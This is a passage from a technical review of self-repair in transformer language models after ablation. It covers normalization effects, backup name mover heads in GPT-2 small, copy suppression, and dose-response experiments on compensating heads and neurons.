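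This shows that the effect is common, but not how much of the self-repair in other studies it explains. The counts depend on the chosen thresholds, and long inputs give many opportunities for a match. Inputs in one of the six datasets averaged more than 1,000 tokens. Edin and colleagues also selected cases that met the conditions under which their formula predicts a small gradient.

Kramár and colleagues found a related problem while testing attribution patching, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a component's output without running each replacement. In Pythia-12B, it badly underestimated the effects of many keys and queries, the vectors a head uses to compute its attention scores. Replacing many of these could change the attention weights considerably, which suggests that the weights were saturated in the intact run. Recomputing the softmax exactly and using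 gradients only for the later steps removed most of the errors.

A single strong token is enough to cause this error. If one token has a score of 5 and eight have scores of 0, the strong token's weight is 0.949. Based on the gradient, lowering its score to 0 should reduce the weight by 0.24. The actual reduction is 0.84, because the weight barely changes at first and then drops steeply. Here the token's importance is clear from ablation and is underestimated only by the gradient. In the cases Edin and colleagues describe, ablating one score also fails to show the token's importance. Kramár and colleagues therefore provide evidence that saturated attention is common, but not that it hides losses from ablation.

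Saturation also affects a self-repair score differently from normalization. If a later head's output stays the same after the ablation, the head adds nothing new to the logit and cannot replace the ablated component's direct effect. It only stops the damage from spreading, which can make a component that works through later heads look unimportant.

However, shifting attention weight can also produce a positive score. Suppose one of two strong tokens carries v, which supports the answer, and the other carries nothing. If an ablation removes the signal that made the head attend to the empty token, the weight on v rises from 0.487 to about 0.95. The head's contribution to the answer almost doubles, so it looks like a backup head in a before-and-after comparison.

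### How to measure what remains

Resample ablation, averaged over several replacements, is a sensible default. Zero ablation tends to change the length of the residual stream vector most, so Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding it or freezing normalization during the ablation.

Researchers should record S′ along with the new logit. They can then undo the final rescaling with one multiplication, even when later components respond:

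new logit × S′/S = logit + change in the ablated component's direct effect + changes in later components' direct effects

All direct effects here use the intact S. The table shows this calculation for three possible outcomes of the earlier example, with an intact logit of 15, a lost direct effect of 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02.

| New logit | Self-repair | Part due to normalization | Part due to later components |
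|---|---|---|---|
| 14.79 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 14.95 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 14.60 | 0.10 | 0.29 | −0.19 |

In the last row, self-repair is positive although the later components made the loss worse. The uncorrected score would hide this breakage.

The multiplication corrects only for the final normalization. Attention and MLP layers also normalize their own inputs, so an ablation can change how strongly later layers respond to everything else in the residual stream. Their outputs may then change for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Researchers can exclude this effect by rerunning the ablation with every normalization divisor frozen at its value from the intact run.

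Freezing the divisor can change the results considerably. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) calculated the direct effect of each head in GPT-2 small twice, once with the divisor from the intact run and once with the divisor recalculated after subtracting the head's output. On average, the two results differed by 49% of the size of the recalculated effect. Subtracting the whole output amounts to zero ablation, so the gap may well be smaller with resampling.

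Researchers should freeze normalization if they want to know whether later components respond to a missing signal, and leave it free if they want to know how well the whole network compensates for its removal, since rescaling is part of what the network does. Publishing both results shows how much of the compensation depends on rescaling.

Baroni and colleagues also offer a way to avoid the choice. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing the divisors with fixed numbers, one normalization step at a time. The models predicted text almost as well afterwards, and the two ways of calculating direct effects agreed exactly. Any self-repair in such a model must come from something other than normalization. But fine-tuning also changes the rest of the model, so the result may not hold for the original.

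Researchers can likewise check for saturation by freezing the attention weights. If the compensation disappears, it depended on later heads shifting their attention. That shift could be passive redistribution, but a true backup head may also work by attending to a new token, so researchers need to look at which scores changed. They can also simultaneously ablate the scores of all tokens that carry the same information. Edin and colleagues argue that this joint effect is relevant if the change under study would affect all of those scores, and that the effect of ablating one score is relevant if it would not.

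The remainder is easiest to interpret when it is reported in logits, with its spread across tokens, and separately for components that originally raised the token's logit and those that lowered it. For a percentage, it is safer to divide the total repair by the total direct effect than to average the percentages for each token. Suppose later components restore 0.3 logits on a token where the direct effect was 1.0, and 0.2 on another where it was 0.01. The two percentages average 1,015%, while the total repair is about 50% of the total direct effect.

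Some compensation seems to remain after these subtractions. The final normalization scales every contribution by the same factor, but in the examples that McGrath and colleagues plotted, one later attention layer contributed substantially more after an ablation while the other attention layers hardly changed. Gong and colleagues found that freezing normalization in GPT-2 small made the signal from the backup heads clearer, so rescaling does not explain that signal.

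## Find the components that take over and test whether they carry the repair

If some self-repair remains after researchers subtract the effects of normalization and saturation, later components must be producing it. The next step is to identify those components and test whether the repair depends on them. Researchers have done this most thoroughly in GPT-2 small for the Mary-and-John task, which they call indirect object identification.

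### The name movers and their backups

In this task, the model has to name "Mary", who receives the drink, and not "John", who gives it. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and found 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for the answer. Early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Heads in the middle layers carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three late heads then attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the residual stream.

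Wang and colleagues called these three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, name movers. The first number is the layer and the second is the head within it, both counted from zero. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so the name movers are close to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended to a single name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

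Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any heads with the same function. They used mean ablation, with averages taken from sentences that contained three unrelated names. The margin between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%, and heads that had contributed little became the main contributors. They kept the eight that affected the margin by at least 2% and did not already belong to another group, and named them backup name movers. They acknowledge that this cut-off was arbitrary.

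The eight heads behave quite differently from one another in the intact network:

| Heads | Behaviour before the removal |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it, much like the name movers |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to both names and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and mostly copies that |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John"; Wang and colleagues describe it as copying the name in one place and as writing negatively in another |

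This does not look like a set of purpose-built spares. A head that copies both names equally adds nothing to the margin between them.

Two of the eight, heads 9.0 and 9.7, cannot respond to the removal. All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so these two run in parallel with name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and before 10.0. They write exactly the same output whether or not the name movers are there. That output may have a larger effect after the removal, because later components treat it differently. The backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9, but not to the loss of 10.0.

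The list of backups is probably also incomplete. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit, which includes the backups, with the full model while removing the same heads from both. The circuit and the model behaved similarly when the researchers removed random heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's margin and the model's up to 3.09 apart, 87% of the original margin. So heads outside the circuit must matter once certain heads inside it are missing.

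### Rank heads by how much their effect grows

Wang and colleagues found the backups by measuring how strongly each head pushed for "Mary" over "John", which requires knowing the right answer. Gong and colleagues developed a method that does not, called conditional co-ablation. It starts from a set of primary heads that researchers already know, here the three name movers, and tests every other head as a candidate:

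1. Run the intact network and record its logits.
2. Ablate the candidate and record how the logits change.
3. Restore the candidate, ablate all the primary heads together, and record the logits as a new baseline.
4. Ablate the candidate as well, and record how the logits change from the new baseline.
5. Calculate the size of each change, and subtract the size from step 2 from the size from step 4.

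The size is the variance of the logit changes across the whole vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability in the intact run and averaged over the prompts. An ablation that raises every logit by the same amount has size zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The subtraction separates backups from heads that are simply important. A head that matters equally with and without the name movers scores zero, while a backup scores above zero because its effect grows when they are absent. Ablating one of the eight backups reduced the margin by 0.046 on average with the name movers present and by 0.102 with them absent.

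Gong and colleagues use a small constructed network to argue that both measurements are necessary. Let q be 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 after their removal. Let b be the activity of a backup, which is 1 unless researchers ablate it. The push toward the answer is

push = q + (1 − q) × b

In the intact network q is 1, so the push is 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating the backup therefore changes nothing, and its gradient is zero. Both are also true of an irrelevant head that does not appear in the formula. If the two heads are equally active, any score based on a head's activity, gradient and individual ablation effect is the same for both. Once the primary heads are gone, the push equals b, so ablating the backup removes the whole push, while ablating the irrelevant head still does nothing.

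Gong and colleagues used 96 prompts from the Mary-and-John task to score the 141 heads other than the name movers. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking method | AUC for the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Ablate each head in the intact network | 0.603 |
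| Best of the standard intact-network scores, based on gradients | 0.665 |
| Ablate each head after removing the name movers, without subtracting | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with normalization frozen | 0.983 |

The result does not depend on zero ablation, the default here, because mean ablation gave 0.974. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalization divisors, the backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads became slightly negative. The other heads far outnumber the backups, so even with an AUC of 0.941, only four of the top eight heads are backups.

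The ranking also depends on which heads researchers remove first. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that most resembled the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall effect on the output. When they removed these sets first instead of the name movers, the average AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore have a specific connection to the name movers and do not respond to just any disturbance of similar size.

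This test favours any method that removes the name movers, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their influence after removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list from the intact network alone. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy names, but contribute little to the margin, and found five, three of them from the original list. Conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.983 on the new list, compared with 0.444 for ablating each head in the intact network.

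The second list also shows the limits of the argument from the constructed network. The proof covers only scores that describe one head at a time, and only backups that have no effect at all in the intact network. Researchers can find likely backups without removing anything, from how heads relate to one another or to the text. Ranking heads by how closely their output size varies with that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93 on the original list. Ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 0.96, although this requires knowing which name is right.

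### Freeze the backups

Conditional co-ablation shows that a head matters more after the removal, but it doesn't show whether the head's output has changed. Gong and colleagues therefore compared the direct contributions to the margin before and after zero-ablating the name movers. The average margin on their prompts is 2.57, lower than the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues found. The row for MLP layers and embedding is the part of the margin that the heads' direct contributions don't account for.

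| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| MLP layers and embedding | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Margin (rounded) | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The backups almost triple their contribution, but they account for only about half of the compensation. The other heads go from opposing "Mary" on balance to supporting it, a change at least as large as the backups' increase. Part of this change comes from two heads that normally suppress the name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the repair by later heads on this task to those two heads.

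To test whether the margin depends on this response, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again, this time freezing the eight backups so that they could contribute only what they normally do. The margin fell by a further 0.57, from 2.29 to about 1.72. Freezing eight random heads instead lowered the margin by 0.27 on average, though this varied widely between sets. The backups' response therefore carries part of the repair.

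Yet freezing stops the backups from gaining 1.11, so one might expect the margin to fall by 1.11 instead of 0.57. The most likely reason for the difference is that freezing also acts like an ablation. It removes support for "Mary" that later components would otherwise have read, and they respond. Heads that suppress the name have less to push against, and other heads may promote it more. The formula for self-repair applies here too:

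self-repair = −0.57 − (−1.11) = 0.54

On this reading, components outside the frozen set make up for about half of what freezing removes. Gong and colleagues do not break the 0.54 down by component, so it is unclear which ones are responsible.

Normalization can explain only a little of it. The contributions in the table use each run's own divisor, so some of the rise from 0.57 to 1.68 could be rescaling, and rescaling continues when the heads are frozen. If rescaling explained all of it, the frozen backups would have to contribute 1.11 instead of 0.57. The divisor would need to shrink by almost half, but ablating a single head typically changes it by around 2%. Removing three heads at once could well change it more, but hardly by that much.

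A large loss from freezing does not identify a backup, however. Gong and colleagues also froze the top eight heads from several other rankings:

| Frozen heads | Documented backups among them (average) | Further loss of margin |
|---|---|---|
| The eight documented backups | 8 | 0.57 |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 |
| Top eight by the best gradient score | 0 | 1.36 |
| Top eight by how closely their output varies with the name movers' | 3 | 1.97 |

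The heads chosen by gradients include none of the documented backups, but freezing them lowers the margin more than twice as much as freezing the backups, possibly because a ranking can include suppressors. A frozen suppressor keeps pushing against "Mary" at full strength even though the name movers no longer support that answer, so freezing it also lowers the margin. Freezing can therefore identify any component whose change helped, whether it pushes harder for the answer or less hard against it. To tell these two cases apart, researchers also need each component's contribution before and after the ablation.

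Gong and colleagues also tested whether removing their own top eight heads has the same effect as removing the documented backups, with the name movers absent in both cases. They describe the match as close, but the two margins differed by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads. A difference of 0.99 is large, since removing all eleven documented heads lowers the margin by only 1.30. The match was better for the probabilities of all tokens, where the divergence was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

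Evidence from other parts of the circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of heads in turn, using three forms of prompt for each, and then froze each remaining head individually to measure how much repair it carried. Heads whose effect had grown more tended to carry more repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12 (1 would mean the two rankings agreed completely). Growth after a removal is a useful hint about which heads to freeze, but researchers still need to freeze them to find out how much repair they carry.

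### What joint damage and gradual responses leave open

Removing the name movers and the backups together lowers the margin far more than removing either group alone. Gong and colleagues measured losses of 0.28 for the name movers, 0.30 for the backups and 1.30 for both. The losses from removing the eleven heads one at a time add up to only 0.67, so the joint loss is 1.9 times the sum. Removing the backups lowers the margin by 0.30 when the name movers are present and by 1.02 when they are already gone.

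Simple voting cannot explain this excess, but saturation can, so the joint damage does not show that the backups responded. In the constructed network, for example, removing the primary heads leaves the backup's activity at 1 and changes only whether the rest of the network uses the backup's output. Only the comparison of outputs and the freezing test show that heads in GPT-2 small changed their outputs.

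This limits what the results from other models can show. Gong and colleagues tested eight models from the Pythia, GPT-Neo, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families on repeated sequences of random tokens. They removed the four strongest induction heads, which continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. They then removed ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. In every model, this did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing ten random heads instead. But in three of the eight models, removing the ten next-strongest induction heads did even more damage. These results show that the chosen heads matter for the task when the main induction heads are absent, but not whether they responded to the removal.

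The way the backups respond in GPT-2 small gives more information. Gong and colleagues scaled the output of the name movers down in steps instead of removing it all at once:

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Length of the backups' output, relative to intact | Margin lost by also ablating one backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
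| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

Both measures rise almost in a straight line. Random heads hardly changed the length of their output, and ablating them did no more harm as the name movers weakened. The steady rise is evidence against a switch that only a serious failure triggers. However, the table shows averages over heads and prompts, and several sharp switches with different thresholds could also average out to a steady rise. The same measurements for individual heads on individual prompts would be more convincing.

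A steady rise could mean either that the backups have a standing coupling to the name movers or that they repair in proportion to the damage. In a standing coupling, the backups' output always depends on what the name movers write, and an ablation only moves that output along the same line. Ahmad and colleagues argue for a standing coupling, based on a linear law they report for seven of the ten heads they could test on this circuit. But proportional repair would also produce a straight line.

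Head 10.6 is one of the backups that most resemble name movers. In the intact network, it already gives 29% of its attention to the right name and adds 0.07 to the margin, so "dormant" is an exaggeration. Removing the name movers triples its contribution to 0.21. This fits a standing coupling, but it also fits a detector that is always slightly active.

The model's weights show how such a coupling could work. McDougall and colleagues multiplied the matrices that determine what a name mover writes by those that determine where a later head attends. This let them calculate how copying a name affects later attention to that name without running the model. They found that backup heads attend less to a name when a name mover has copied it. The name movers therefore inhibit the backups during ordinary use, and removing the name movers lifts this inhibition.

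The backups may still be correcting errors. A trained network's weights are fixed, so even a true error detector's response would already be built into them. The coupling explains how the backups come to supply the name, but not why training produced heads that can copy the name and do so less when another head already has.

### Later heads may do whatever is still undone

One possible explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis that Rushing and Nanda discuss, in which a later head does a task only if no earlier head has done it. On this view, the backups are ordinary name movers later in the model, and earlier heads have usually done the Mary-and-John task before the backups run.

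Rushing and Nanda point out that the backup heads also copy names on more general text when no component has been removed, so they don't do this only after failures. This fits the hypothesis well, but it would also be true if the heads had overlapping functions and were active under different conditions.

The backups also began to move names when given the name movers' input. Rushing and Nanda note that this amounts to skipping the intervening layers, including the name movers. The experiment is therefore a more drastic version of removing the name movers, not an independent test. But it shows that the information the backups need is already in the residual stream before the name movers act, as repair requires.

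Heads that repress themselves are more direct evidence for a "done" signal. Rushing and Nanda fed head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium its own output at 1, 3 and 5 times the normal size, and the head's direct effect fell in proportion to the amount they added.

But normalization alone could weaken the head. Adding a large vector to the residual stream increases the stream's norm, so the normalization before the attention layer scales down everything else the head reads. Other heads became stronger or showed a mixture of both effects, so a "done" signal is at most a feature of some heads.

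If there is such a signal, it seems to be separate from the predicted answer. McDougall and colleagues split the change caused by ablating the name movers into the part along the direction that raises the correct name's logit and the rest. They then passed one part at a time to the later heads, with normalization frozen. For most backup heads, leaving out the part along the name's direction made little difference. These heads apparently respond to something else that the name movers write, rather than to whether "Mary" is already the leading candidate. It could be a mark that the task is done, or a side effect of name moving that influences the backup heads' attention.

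Research on how predictions change across layers supports the broader idea that layers refine them. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes models as guessing first and then refining. In tasks with a fixed set of labels, early layers move those labels to the top of the ranking, and deeper layers narrow the prediction to one of them. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that running a block of layers several times on the same internal state improves accuracy modestly but consistently, without further training. This would be expected if layers improve a draft prediction, since a second pass can improve it further.

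However, gradual improvement is weak evidence for self-repair, because the prediction would also improve as more components contributed independently, without responding to one another. The iterative inference hypothesis depends on the stronger claim that a later head does more because an earlier one did less. Among the evidence here, only experiments that change a head's input are relevant to that claim.

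One piece of evidence against the hypothesis is the informal observation that induction heads and previous-token heads seem to go unrepaired. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a model may need these basic functions on every prompt and so has specific heads dedicated to them. They give an example of a specialised sequence that later layers do not easily replace, which includes the heads that steer the name movers away from "John".

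The measurements by Gong and colleagues agree with only part of this. The rank correlation between a head's growth and the repair it carried was 0.07 after removing the heads that steer the name movers, and 0.03 after removing the heads that detect a repeated name. For induction heads it was 0.19, close to the 0.20 for name movers, so induction heads may have some backups after all. But a rank correlation does not show how much of the loss those backups restore, which could be very little.

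Models that make predictions from tables show a similar limit. Balef and colleagues interpret their layer-skipping experiments as strong support for iterative inference, but most of the models were highly sensitive to skipping the first layer. The two models that were less sensitive to losing early layers both process the data before it reaches the first of these layers. Refinement seems to need a usable representation to start from. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for tasks that several late heads can do from the same information, such as copying a name, and least plausible for the earlier steps that prepare this information.

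## Test whether the compensation is suppression being released

Some of the components responsible for the repair may only be suppressing the answer less. In the partial erasure example, an early component adds 1 to a token's logit and a later one subtracts 0.7. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over its function.

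This is release of suppression, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. It requires the later component to respond to the early one. If a third component drove both, ablating the early one would leave the subtraction in place, and the logit would fall by the full 1.

### Heads that suppress copying

The best-understood suppressor is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues found that its one main role on ordinary web text is what they call copy suppression. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

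The head's weights fit this description. McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change the logits if it attended to a single token. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token's own logit was among the ten that fell the most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a single token, and in 95.7% of cases it would attend most to that token.

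To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they removed everything else the head does. They kept only its attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowers those tokens' logits. This changed the model's predictions 76.9% less than removing the head's whole direct effect did.

In the Mary-and-John task, the right name also appears earlier in the text, so head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, lower its logit. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, these two heads attended less to "Mary" and lowered its logit less. The researchers attribute 39% of the repair to the two heads, calculated as the change in their contribution to the margin divided by the total change across all later heads. Nearly all of this 39% was suppression being released, because the name movers almost entirely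 control what the two heads do on this task.

Backup heads also raise the margin, but they work the opposite way:

| Type of head | When a name mover has copied "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | After the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | Attends more to "Mary" | Lowers its logit | Lowers it less |
| Backup | Attends less to "Mary" | Raises its logit | Raises it more |

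In the Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues also removed the output of the name-copying heads from the input of selected later heads only, leaving it in place for the rest of the network. The suppressors still weakened, but the backups, which had responded to a full ablation, hardly changed. The suppressors therefore seem to react to the copied name itself, and the backups to some wider change in the network. GPT-2 small may differ, because its weights suggest that the name movers directly influence where the backups attend.

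Copy suppression can also make a head do more after an ablation. When head 10.7 lowers a word's logit, head 11.10 has less to suppress. If researchers ablate 10.7, the word stays strongly predicted and 11.10 often suppresses it instead. Head 11.10 responds to how strongly the model is predicting a repeated word at that point, so it doesn't need to detect that anything is missing.

### Neurons that suppress

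Rushing and Nanda found similar behaviour in single neurons. They ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP layer, and selected the tokens on which that layer repaired the most. For each token, they then picked the neuron that repaired the most. This neuron usually suppressed the correct token in the intact model and suppressed it less after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole nearly always promoted that token. Neurons like these could explain why the late MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues studied suppressed the answer less after an ablation.

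A single neuron can restore a noticeable share of an ablated head's direct effect, even though an MLP layer in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. When Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8, the top neuron in the final layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens they examined. They again examined only the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest.

The neurons involved in self-repair change with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the selected tokens. This is consistent with each suppressing neuron handling a particular group of related words.

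These results may make the repair look more concentrated than it is. Choosing the top neuron separately for each token selects for large changes, including ones that other neurons cancel out. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the layer change slightly, some up and some down. The changes in the top few neurons can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair.

### How much of the repair is release?

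Gupta and colleagues measured release separately from the other responses. In the intact GPT-2 XL, the suppressors lowered the margin between the two names by 0.41 logits. Ablating the ten strongest name-copying heads released 0.32 logits of this suppression, a third of the 0.97 logits of self-repair. Other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51 logits, and normalization supplied the rest.

The share varies greatly between models. The table shows results for six Pythia models after ablations that removed about 0.8 logits of direct effect. MLP layers and normalization account for the remaining repair. A negative value in the last column means the margin rose.

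| Model | Direct effect lost | Release | Change in other heads | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.58 |

The release of suppression accounted for most of the repair only in the smallest model. In the 1B model, other heads made up for more than the whole loss, and in the 1.4B model they made up for nearly all of it. The largest models had little suppression to release, with about 0.2 logits at 12B compared with 1.1 at 410M.

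However, the split depends on which heads count as suppressors. Gupta and colleagues selected two in each model, so any others would be counted under "other heads".

The suppressors can also contribute to the compensation when their release is close to zero. In the 1B model, one head produced most of the positive response. Freezing that head caused a loss of only 0.10 logits, but freezing the two suppressors as well caused a further loss of 0.94. A likely reason is that the suppressors keep suppressing the name when the responding head restores it, but suppress it less when that head is frozen, which makes up for much of the loss.

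### Set a dose instead of removing a component

An ordinary ablation compares only two states of the network, so it cannot show whether a later component responds gradually or switches on. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The margin was the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong verdict.

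In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. Suppose a core neuron has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with a midpoint of m = (a + a′) / 2. Setting the neuron to the value v gives a dose of

dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value. A dose of −1 gives it its partner's value, which signals the wrong verdict. A dose of 0 puts it halfway between these values, where it signals neither verdict.

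Standard ablations also correspond to doses, but researchers do not choose them. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, and that its average over the whole dataset is 2.5:

| Replacement | New value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean ablation | 2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Resample from a similar true statement | 3 | +1 | −1 |
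| Resample from a similar false statement | 1 | −1 | +1 |

None of these replacements removes the signal, which would require a dose of 0. Zero ablation more than reverses the signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one. The dose also becomes extreme when the two normal values are close together. If they were 2.1 and 1.9, mean ablation would give a dose of +5 on the true statement. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 with mean ablation. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation of name mover 9.6 gave a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for name mover 9.9.

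With resampling, one replacement may leave the signal unchanged and another may reverse it. Some of the variation in self-repair between tokens may therefore come from differences in how much the replacement changes the signal.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured what each later neuron contributed at a given dose. They call this a nested intervention:

1. Run the statement with the core at the chosen dose and record the margin.
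2. Run the partner statement with its own core at the same dose and record the later neuron's value.
3. Run the original statement again at that dose, give the later neuron the value from step 2, and record how far the margin falls.

The fall is the later neuron's contribution. It is positive if the neuron was supporting the right verdict and negative if it was opposing it. The core has the same dose in both runs of the original statement, so the loss of the core's own signal cancels out. Unlike a direct effect, this contribution includes the neuron's effects through later layers.

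### A line or a bend?

Between doses of −1 and +1, Ahmad and colleagues found that contributions roughly follow a straight line:

contribution = own + gain × dose

"Own" is the contribution at a dose of 0. At that dose the core has the same value on both statements, so any difference in the later neuron's value must come from other parts of the network. If the gain is negative, the neuron contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If the gain is positive, they call it a relay, because it passes the core's signal on.

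A component that switches on at a loss should produce a bend, while a standing coupling should produce a straight line. Here is an illustration of both:

| Dose | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing coupling | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Switch with a threshold at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested its predictions at +½ and −½. R² measures how much of the variation a line predicts, where 1 is perfect. At the new doses, R² ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 across the four models.

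This score doesn't rule out a switch. A line fitted to the switch in the table at +1, 0 and −1 predicts 0.08 and 0.58 at the half doses, close to the true values of 0 and 0.5, and gets an R² of 0.89. The fit at the original three doses is better evidence, because there the line misses the switch badly at 0 and would get an R² of only 0.75. Ahmad and colleagues report three-dose R² values between 0.94 and 0.98 for the four neurons they feature, one from each model, but they chose these neurons from among the best fits.

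The tests also don't show that the response is exactly linear. A slightly curved line predicted the half doses better than a straight one, with about a sixth of the squared error. As with the backup heads, averaging over hundreds of statements could also hide switches with different thresholds. The results count most strongly against a single sharp threshold shared by all statements.

### What the dose experiment found

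Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later "directions", most of them single neurons and the rest parts of attention heads or MLP layers. The gain was reliably different from zero for 68 of these, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had gains close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

Counterweights may be less common in the network as a whole than in Ahmad and colleagues' sample, which includes only directions whose weights strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake".

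The weights also partly indicate which directions respond. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction the core writes with the directions each later neuron reads. Closer alignment went with larger gains, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This supports the view that the coupling exists before any intervention. But alignment can't be used to tell whether a neuron is a counterweight or a relay, and it predicts the size of the neuron's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the gain.

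Normalization explains very little of the response. Ahmad and colleagues checked one featured neuron in each of three models and found that rescaling could account for at most 4.5% of the change. At sufficiently strong doses, all three neurons also switched from pushing against the right verdict to pushing for it, and rescaling cannot cause that reversal. The 4.5% limit applies only to changes in dose, and normalization can matter more when an ablation deletes a component.

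They also tested the law on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the ten heads in the known circuit that come late enough to respond, seven followed the law, all with negative gains. Head 10.7 had the strongest gain, at −0.89, and the next strongest was −0.13. The seven include several backup heads, so "counterweight" covers both heads that push less against the name and heads that push more for it.

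Head 11.10 was an exception because its response was curved. It receives much of the core's signal through head 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues set the doses of 10.7 and the name movers together, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight, so a curved response doesn't prove there is a switch either.

The other two exceptions, heads 10.1 and 10.6, barely responded. This is surprising because they are two of the backups most like name movers, and Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers tripled the contribution of 10.6. A possible explanation is that changing the dose alters which name the name movers signal but keeps whatever their output has in common on both prompts. If that common part includes a signal that the copying is done, the signal remains at every dose, and a backup that activates only when it disappears would not respond. With different reference values, all ten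 heads had reliable gains, so the result for these two is uncertain.

### A straight line does not rule out correction

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is only the "passive release" of a coupling that was there all along, and that the network does not react to the loss. The evidence for such a coupling is good, but the response could still be error correction. A simple cruise control corrects a car's speed by proportional control, which means it opens the throttle in proportion to how far the speed is below its target. The proportion is fixed before the car reaches a hill, and a graph of throttle against speed is a straight line.

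If a component corrects a fixed fraction g of the difference between a signal and its target, then

correction = g × (target − signal) = g × target − g × signal

This has the same form as the law of Ahmad and colleagues, with a gain of −g. The slope therefore cannot distinguish correction from suppression, but the height of the line can help. A component that restores the normal signal has a target of +1, so it should contribute nothing in the intact network and push toward the right verdict at a dose of 0. A component that only opposes the core should push against the right verdict in the intact network and contribute nothing at a dose of 0.

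The table compares these predictions for g = 0.1 with values calculated from the published fits. The first number in each neuron's label is its layer.

| Component | Dose +1 | Dose 0 | Dose −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional correction | 0 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Opposition to the core only | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
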